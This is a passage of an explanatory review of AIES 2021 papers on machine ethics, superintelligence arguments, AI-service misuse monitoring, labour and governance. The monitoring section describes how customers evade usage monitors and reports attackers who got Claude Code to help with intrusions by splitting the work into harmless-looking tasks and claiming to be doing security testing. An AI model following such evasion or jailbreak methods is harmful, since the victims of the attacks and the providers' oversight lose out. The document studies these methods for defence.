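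Wang also complains that Goodman and Chang never say what goes wrong when a machine overlooks a hard choice. Very little goes wrong when the choice is between desserts, but Wang's case of donated livers is more serious. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules for sharing livers across the United States. Wider sharing gives patients in different regions more equal access, but the organs must travel further. The researchers discarded the rules that were worse in every respect and left the choice among the others to policymakers. A program that fixed in advance how to trade off equality against deaths would have made that choice for them, perhaps without anyone noticing. Different groups of patients would also want different trade-offs. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends Chang's idea to such conflicts and treats them as political.

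### Building norms into machines

Machine ethics is research on building moral rules or moral reasoning into an AI system's decisions. In *Computing Plans that Signal Normative Compliance*, Grastien, Benn and Thiébaux want a robot to choose plans that are not only permissible but unambiguously so to an observer who sees only part of what it does. Otherwise, people may distrust the robot or interfere with it when it has done nothing wrong.

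In their example, a truck must carry a package from a depot D to a town T and return. The shortest road runs through C, which the truck may cross only when empty. At points B1, B2 and B3, on other roads, it can send a message at a cost of 0.1. After the trip, an observer receives the messages in order, with no times or directions.

The lowest-cost permissible plan that sends a message goes out through B1 and returns through C, so the observer receives one message from B1. A truck that broke the rule by going out through C and returning through B1 would produce the same record.

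Grastien and colleagues count a plan as acceptable when

$$\text{cost}(\pi_i)-\text{cost}(\pi_p)\ge\delta$$

Here πₚ is the lowest-cost permissible plan, πᵢ is the lowest-cost forbidden plan that looks the same to the observer, and δ is a threshold that the designer sets. The idea is that a rational truck would not accept much extra cost to break a rule and hide it.

The table illustrates this with invented distances. The distance between D and T is 4 through C, 6 through B1, and 7 through B2 and then B3.

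| Permissible plan | Its cost | Cheapest forbidden plan with the same record | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out by B1, back by C, no message | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| The same, with a message from B1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0 |
| Out past B2 and B3 with a message from each, back by C | 11.2 | 15.2 | 4 |

With a threshold of 3, only the last plan passes. Two messages show the direction of travel, so a cheating truck would have to take a detour to send them in the right order. The honest truck's cost is 1.2 higher than that of its lowest-cost permissible trip.

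The algorithm finds the lowest-cost permissible plan, then looks for the lowest-cost forbidden plan that matches its record. It accepts the permissible plan if the cost gap is large enough. Otherwise, it rules out that record and starts again. Deciding whether any acceptable plan exists is EXPSPACE-hard, so in the worst case the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

The method also relies on the observer knowing the costs and believing that the driver tries to minimise them. If the driver has another reason to visit C, such as selling the package there, a detour costing 4 might be worth it and the messages would prove little.

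Other researchers worked on how to make a machine obey its rules. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein start from planners that look for the best way to do a task within ethical constraints, even when the results of actions are uncertain. According to their abstract in AIES's *Paper session 7* (2021), they add the idea of a moral community, which in philosophy usually means those whose interests count morally. For example, a delivery robot that considers only its customer's interests will block a corridor that it would leave clear if it considered everyone in the building. Nashed and colleagues devised ethical frameworks for situations where a moral community matters, and compared them in experiments.

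Chaput and colleagues, who spoke in the same session, used "judging agents" with explicit moral rules to evaluate the behaviour of "learning agents", which adjust to do better. In a simulated electricity grid, the learning agents adapted to the judges' rules, even when the rules changed. Designers can add judges with different moral views, which gives the learning agents more information, but Robinson's problem returns whenever the judges disagree.

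Many norms, such as keeping out of a surgeon's way, have never been written down as rules. AIES listed a student project by Markus Peschl on training reinforcement learning agents to follow such norms. In 2022 Peschl and three co-authors published MORAL, a method that learns separate reward functions from different people's demonstrations and then weights them using answers to questions. They tested it on simulated delivery and emergency tasks. Goodman's objection applies to the result because the weights combine the reward functions on a single scale.

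People sometimes have good reason to break a norm, but all of this treats doing so as a failure. In a paper that Marija Slavkovik co-wrote for a 2026 conference on multi-agent systems, a monitoring system separates four kinds of disobedience. It punishes direct violations and waives the penalty for justified exceptions. It penalizes civil disobedience but also records it as a sign that the rule may need reform. It also punishes trolls, whose disobedience has no influence on reform.

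### The argument that a superintelligence already exists

A superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The chairs' call had mentioned existential risk, and Dominic Leggett's poster was the only paper with superintelligence in its title. In *Feeding the Beast*, Leggett argues from five premises that corporate capitalism may already be a superintelligence, and that researchers are therefore wrong to look for the danger in the future.

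1. A computer is anything that turns inputs into outputs by following rules, whatever it is made of. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine would have been entirely mechanical.
2. A market does this. Supply and demand go in, traders make offers and contracts, and an allocation of goods comes out.
3. Corporate markets pursue one goal, the highest return on capital. Shareholders can lose only what they invest, so most care only about the return. The law makes managers put shareholders first, and competition starves companies that put anything else first.
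4. This system has the abilities that the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects of a superintelligence. It coordinates more than any human could plan, protects itself and its goal by influencing the media and politicians, acquires resources, and improves its own thinking by driving the development of faster computers.
5. A superintelligence that values human life only as a means to its goal is an existential threat.

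The comparison was not new. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* had suggested that the pursuit of profit might have "gone feral", and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang had compared superintelligent AI with capitalism. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied to Chiang that both belong to a wider class of optimisation processes. Evolution, for example, optimises for reproductive fitness, and politics for electability.

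That reply suggests that the fourth premise is the weakest. Evolution has also produced things no human could plan, yet nobody thinks evolution can reason about chemistry or write a legal brief. A market is very good at setting prices, but people and their machines do most of the other intellectual work in an economy. If their abilities count as the market's, they could equally count as those of science or governments, which have other goals.

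The evidence that the market protects itself is also mixed. Companies lobby, often successfully, but they also lobby against each other. In 1987 governments agreed to restrict chemicals that damage the ozone layer, even though companies profited from them. Leggett could answer that the market allowed the restrictions because they cost companies little. But then both failed and successful regulations would support the theory, and it would be hard to say what could count against it.

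Much of Leggett's worry holds without the fourth premise, because an economy that puts profit first could do terrible damage to the climate without being intelligent. But the argument would no longer give a reason to think that people couldn't stop such an economy, since Bostrom's fear depends on an opponent that can outthink everyone who tries to stop it.

### How far apart ethics and safety researchers are

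Leggett used an idea from AI safety, which is largely about controlling powerful systems and preventing catastrophe, to make a complaint about corporate power more typical of AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in the two fields work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. Only 9.5% of these matched keywords from both fields.

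They then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. They could connect 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher within five co-author steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. The fields are therefore more separate than chance would predict, but most such pairs would be unconnected within that distance even by chance.

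Their claim that the link between the fields depends on a few people is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the divide between the fields. The labels are also rough, since a single keyword from the other field makes a paper "mixed", and 51% of the authors in the network count as mixed.

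The data include 583 AIES papers before filtering. Even if all of them passed the filter, they would make up only 9% of the papers analysed, so the results mainly describe other conferences.

Co-authorship is also a poor guide to what happened at AIES 2021. Butlin, Robinson, Goodman and Leggett each wrote alone, as philosophers often do, and a single-author paper creates no links in a co-authorship network. Survival and Flourishing, which funds projects on humanity's long-term survival, supported Butlin's work on alignment, and he presented it at a conference where fairness was the largest subject. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their method misses this kind of intellectual exchange.

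## Papers on governing AI: misuse, research impacts, jobs and migration

Butlin and Robinson asked what an AI system should aim at. Other authors at AIES 2021 studied the companies that sell AI, the researchers who develop it and the public bodies that use it. One recurring problem in their papers is that the people best placed to prevent a harm often can't see it or have little reason to look for it.

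### Watching customers for signs of misuse

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out ready-made AI models for tasks like recognising faces or turning speech into text. A customer can send a photo and get back a result without needing training data or expertise. The provider usually doesn't know what the result is for. Javadi (2020), in *Usage Pattern Monitoring for the misuse of 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, noted that Microsoft and Amazon offered face recognition but ruled out its use for surveillance, and asked how the companies would know if a customer broke the rule.

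In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020), his research group at Cambridge had already proposed that providers look for signs of misuse in how customers use a service. In *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, presented at the 2021 conference, Javadi, Norval and colleagues called these signs "misuse indicators" and drew up a taxonomy of the choices involved in designing one.

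| Area | Dimension | What the designer has to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Source information | Access level | Metadata, such as the number of requests, or the content itself |
| | Sensitivity | How private the information is |
| Misuse analysis | Type | Trait-based or discovery-based |
| | Scale | Computing costs, and whether to study one customer or compare many |
| | Robustness | Whether it works, whether its data are representative, and how customers could evade it |
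| Record keeping | Duration | Temporary or permanent |
| | Sensitivity | How private the stored records are |

Trait-based analysis looks for a known warning sign, while discovery-based analysis looks for unusual behaviour without specifying it in advance. Javadi and colleagues did discovery-based analysis by grouping customers according to usage patterns and picking out those who didn't fit.

Their example of a known warning sign is a customer who uses a face service to detect many different people. Software converts each face into a list of numbers, and photos of the same person produce similar lists. A clustering program groups similar lists, so the number of groups is roughly the number of people.

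In a hypothetical example, an office that uses a face recognition service to open its front door and a van that drives around a city centre with a camera each send the service 40,000 photos a month. The office's photos form about 200 clusters, one per employee, and the van's form about 30,000. The number of requests alone would not distinguish the two uses.

An alert in this scheme leads to an investigation of the customer rather than an automatic ban, because a high count can have an innocent explanation. A wedding photographer who sorts pictures by guest, for example, would also send in thousands of faces.

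Counting different faces is the useful indicator, but it is intrusive because the provider has to analyse and at least briefly keep data about people who never dealt with it. The provider could protect them by checking only metadata first, but the van in the example above would pass that check. A customer could also evade the count by splitting its photos among ten accounts. The provider could catch this by comparing faces across accounts, but it would then hold a searchable collection of faces from many customers, which is close to the surveillance it was trying to prevent. Deleting the data after each count would help, but the provider would then miss a customer who works slowly.

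The stakes are higher if providers have to report their findings to the government. LawAI, which publishes legal research on AI, discusses proposals for mandatory monitoring and reporting in the United States. It warns that people may reasonably expect to use AI tools without government surveillance. But it argues that governments should not avoid carefully designed oversight, and compares the proposals with the Bank Secrecy Act, which already requires banks to keep records and report suspicious activity.

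AI companies now publish accounts of the misuse they find. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers split their work into small tasks that looked harmless individually, and told the model they were doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic detected the campaign and banned the accounts. A monitor that checked each request separately could easily have missed it, so the case supports both the worry about evasion and the argument for looking at patterns of use.

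### What researchers wrote about the effects of their work

Monitoring of this kind begins once a service is on sale. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tried to make researchers think about consequences earlier by requiring every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering both good and bad effects on society. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) studied these statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*.

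The rules were unclear. Under the organisers' guidance, reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. Researchers with theoretical papers could simply write that their work had no foreseeable consequences for society. About 9% of submissions had no statement, although every accepted paper needed one in its final version. Most submitted statements were about 100 words long.

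Nanayakkara and colleagues put the 1,899 accepted papers in random order. Nanayakkara read the statements one by one and sorted passages into themes, and the three researchers met regularly to check the sorting. They stopped after 300 statements, when new ones were adding little, then went back through all 300 to count.

| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
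| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% |
| Privacy | 19.3% |
| Generalisability | 15.3% |
| Accuracy | 12.7% |
| Interpretability | 10.3% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Employment | 6.3% |
| Media and misinformation | 6% |
| Wider access to technology | 5.7% |

With a random sample of this size, the figure for bias could be off by four or five percentage points, so the order of themes with similar figures is uncertain. It is clearer that many authors wrote about technical virtues such as efficiency. Some explained why efficiency would matter to anyone else, for example because it saves energy, but others treated it as good in itself. Authors used "bias" to mean discrimination or statistical error, and readers couldn't always tell which.

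Authors mentioned who might be affected in 64.3% of the statements, though often only by naming a field such as healthcare. Some listed only benefits. In 27 statements, authors said or implied that theoretical work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences, while in 30 others they acknowledged that their theoretical work might have indirect or potential effects. In 24% of statements, authors said or implied who should deal with the risks, and in another 7.3% they recommended precautions without saying who should take them.

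Whether the requirement worked depends on its purpose, which the organisers had left vague. It produced writing about society, which earlier researchers had found to be "extremely rare" in influential machine learning papers. The statements are weaker evidence that anyone reflected seriously. In a separate survey of 50 researchers, most had spent less than two hours on theirs. Nanayakkara and colleagues also judged that most authors wrote them near the end of a project, when it was too late to change much. They suggested interviewing researchers and following the statements over several years to find out whether the requirement affected what people chose to study.

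In March 2021, two months before AIES met, the NeurIPS organisers replaced the compulsory broader impact statement with a checklist. One of its questions was whether the paper discussed positive and negative effects on society, and authors could answer "no" or "not applicable" if they gave a reason. The checklist takes less effort than the statement but gives researchers like Nanayakkara much less to analyse. By 2025 the organisers were rejecting papers without a checklist before review.

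### Which workers gain and which lose

Only 19 of the 300 statements mentioned employment. Katya Klinova, of the non-profit Partnership on AI, and the economist Anton Korinek thought that AI developers neglected the subject because they regarded job losses as unavoidable. They argued that developers had come to see an unfair system as unacceptable, but still left workers and taxpayers to cope with a system that put millions out of work. Their paper, *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021), gave people without training in economics a way to judge a system's effect on the demand for labour.

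They warn against the popular shortcut of favouring AI that "augments" workers over AI that replaces them. In their example, a new tool lets each worker produce 10% more per hour. If the company can't sell more than before, it needs fewer workers, even though the tool replaced nobody directly. If it cuts its prices, sales may grow enough to save the jobs or create new ones.

A simple formula shows when this happens. Suppose that labour is the company's only cost and it passes the whole saving on to customers. Then

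$$\frac{L_1}{L_0}=g^{\,\varepsilon-1}$$

Here *L*₀ and *L*₁ are the number of workers before and after, *g* is the factor by which output per worker grows (1.1 in the example), and ε is the elasticity of demand, or how strongly sales respond to price. A company with 100 workers would need about 95 if ε is 0.5, 100 if it is 1, and 110 if it is 2. With no price cut and no extra sales, it would need about 91.

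Klinova and Korinek's full method has seven questions, because an AI system's effects spread beyond the company that adopts it. They apply the method to chatbots that answer customers' queries.

| Kind of effect | Question | Answer for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who loses work? | Customer service staff, with large centres in the US, India and the Philippines |
| Direct | Who gains work? | Engineers, salespeople and managers, probably fewer in number and mostly graduates |
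| Demand | Will the company sell more? | Perhaps, if it cuts prices or offers more support, which would raise hiring somewhat |
| Vertical | What happens to suppliers? | They sell fewer workstations and less office space, but more of other inputs if sales grow |
| Horizontal | What happens to competitors? | They may lose sales and cut staff |
| Horizontal | What happens to complementary products? | Little |
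| Reallocation | How do wages adjust? | Down for unskilled workers and up for AI engineers, while owners earn more |

They conclude that chatbots will probably increase inequality. Driverless grocery delivery has a milder effect, since many displaced drivers could find work assembling orders in the shops. These jobs might even outnumber the old driving jobs if households that used to do their own shopping switch to delivery.

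The method is better at identifying who gains and who loses than at predicting the total effect, because some answers point in opposite directions and Klinova and Korinek don't estimate the size of each effect. They acknowledge that it leaves out job quality. If an AI system replaced a million good jobs with 3.5 million precarious ones at the same pay, demand for labour would rise, but it would be hard to call this progress for workers.

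The harder problem is giving companies a motive to limit job losses. Klinova and Korinek compare these losses to pollution, a harm that a company causes others without paying for it, and argue that developers should limit them even where no law requires it. But a company that holds back may lose business to one that doesn't, which was also part of Leggett's case about corporations. Their other proposal, that governments stop favouring machines over workers through the tax system, seems more likely to work because it would change the incentives for every company at once.

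Economists have since looked for the effects of AI in customer service, among other occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used US payroll records to follow employment after late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service and software development, fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly used AI to automate tasks.

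This fits Klinova and Korinek's advice to ask which workers lose, since an average over all ages would have hidden much of the change. The study covers only part of their framework, though, because payroll records show how many people an occupation employs but not the extra jobs that lower prices might create elsewhere. Its first version also stopped in July 2025, before companies had AI agents as capable as those of 2026.

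### Where AI researchers want to live

The AI engineers who gain in the chatbot example are also unusually free to choose where they work. Governments compete for them, and their choices affect which countries develop AI and whose rules apply. In *Skilled and Mobile*, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) asked researchers about their plans.

They wrote to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Most of the sample came from the 2018 meetings, and the rest had taken part in an earlier survey of authors from 2015. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 people (17%) completed the questionnaire. Compared with 446 people who hadn't responded, respondents were more likely to work in universities and had somewhat weaker citation records, so the results may describe academics better than the most sought-after researchers in industry.

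The main question was which countries respondents thought they had more than a 25% chance of moving to for work or study within three years. Among those living outside each country, 58% chose the United States, 35% the United Kingdom, 28% Canada, 25% Switzerland and 16% France. Only 22% of the whole sample lived outside the United States and did not choose it. China appealed mainly to people who had taken their first degree there, 53% of whom chose it.

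Germany's absence from the top five is weak evidence about its appeal, because it wasn't on the list of answers and respondents could choose it only by typing it in. A 25% chance of moving is also much weaker than a decision to move.

Respondents could select several reasons for choosing a country:

- professional opportunities (91%)
- lifestyle and culture (79%)
- the political climate (66%)
- friends, family or other personal ties (60%)
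- easy immigration or incentives to move (47%)
- immigration difficulties where they lived now (24%)

The last figure is hard to interpret because citizens don't have immigration difficulties. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore used people living outside the country of their first degree as a rough substitute for non-citizens. In the United States, 40% of this group counted current immigration difficulties among their reasons, compared with 14% in Switzerland.

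In the survey, 69% of researchers living in the United States, the most popular destination, considered visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good AI research there. The figure was 44% in the United Kingdom, 29% in Canada, and between 10% and 18% in Switzerland, China, Germany and France. The American figure is fairly reliable because the sample included 209 US residents. The sample had only 21 residents of China, so one answer there changes the result by about five points.

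US policy has since become more restrictive in at least one respect. In September 2025, President Donald Trump signed a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 with new petitions for workers abroad to enter on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled professionals. The requirement was set to last 12 months unless extended. The survey suggests that many researchers would still want to come, since far more of them cared about professional opportunities than about easy immigration. But they would need an employer able to pay the fee, and a university department hiring a junior scientist often can't afford it, though a large AI company can for a researcher it badly wants.

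### Audits, assessments and the public

Governments also use AI to help choose staff or allocate services, and people usually can't choose to deal with a different government. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) discuss an official who uses software that rates CVs to hire staff. She has had little training, her managers press her to use the software, and she doesn't know that it is unsuitable for the post she is filling. She can truthfully tell a rejected applicant that she relied on the best tool available to her, but this isn't an adequate answer. The people who could give a better one, such as her managers and the software company, may not owe the applicant any explanation.

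Loi and Spielkamp argue that accountability requires someone who is responsible for a decision, someone else who has a right to hear the reasons, and a possible sanction. They looked for these in 16 guidelines on AI in the public sector, chosen from an inventory of 172 kept by Spielkamp's organisation, AlgorithmWatch. The guidelines contained plenty about documentation, testing and risk management. These are good practice, but an agency can do all of them without answering to anyone outside it, and Loi and Spielkamp found little clarity about who was entitled to demand answers.

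Loi and Spielkamp describe two ways to supply the missing entitlement. An agency can publish information so that citizens can judge the agency directly. Or the law can give auditors the right to truthful answers to specific questions and let courts punish an agency that refuses. In the second case, the public exercises control through its lawmakers, provided that the auditors are accountable too. Loi and Spielkamp admit in a footnote about financial auditing that "these systems often fail, sometimes spectacularly."

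Their argument applies even if audits don't improve decisions. If the head of a software company had better principles than the government and quietly built them into the software the government buys, citizens might be better off, but they would no longer be governing themselves. This is a strong reason to keep audits even where the software works well, though it will persuade only people who value self-government for its own sake.

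Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, were more concerned with what an assessor measures. An impact assessment is a documented study of the effects a system may have on people. Watkins and colleagues examined five established kinds, including environmental and human rights assessments, and made six observations for anyone planning a version for algorithms:

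- It isn't obvious what counts as an impact. Lenders designed credit scores for loans, but landlords and insurers now use them too, so an assessor has to decide where the effects of a score end.
- The timing changes what an assessor can find. Before a system is in use, developers can still alter the design. Afterwards, assessors can observe effects that nobody predicted.
- Public participation doesn't make anyone accountable to the public. A consultation can be a show of concern, or can expose a vulnerable group to further harm.
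- Assessments change the relations between institutions. Under US environmental law, developers face campaigners in a formal procedure, whereas a company that commissions a human rights assessment decides for itself what to do about the findings.
- Measuring an impact doesn't repair the harm. Assessors can even help to excuse severe harm to a few people by setting it against small benefits to many.
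- An assessment involves comparing a system with the alternatives, which gives people with little power an opening to argue for a different one.

These observations rest on a distinction between harms, which people experience, and impacts, the measurable substitutes that institutions record. A planner can calculate a building project's effect on a city's tax revenue more easily than its effect on a neighbourhood's sense of community, so the planner's report may be accurate about revenue but miss what residents most care about.

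The two approaches would catch different failures if applied to the hiring software. Loi and Spielkamp's auditor could compel the managers to explain why they bought the software and pushed staff to use it. But if the auditor checked only how often the software agreed with past hiring decisions, the software might pass while repeating old discrimination. An assessor following Watkins and colleagues would question that measure and look for harms it left out, but might have no power to make the agency act. An assessor paid by the software company would also have a conflict of interest like the one Abdalla and Abdalla saw in company-funded academics.

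Loi and Spielkamp would be more directly useful to an official drafting a rule, because Watkins and colleagues deliberately avoid recommending a single design. But even if a law gave auditors every power Loi and Spielkamp want, someone would still have to decide what the auditors should measure. Watkins and colleagues want a wide range of people to inform that decision, which in this case would include the applicants whom the software rejects.
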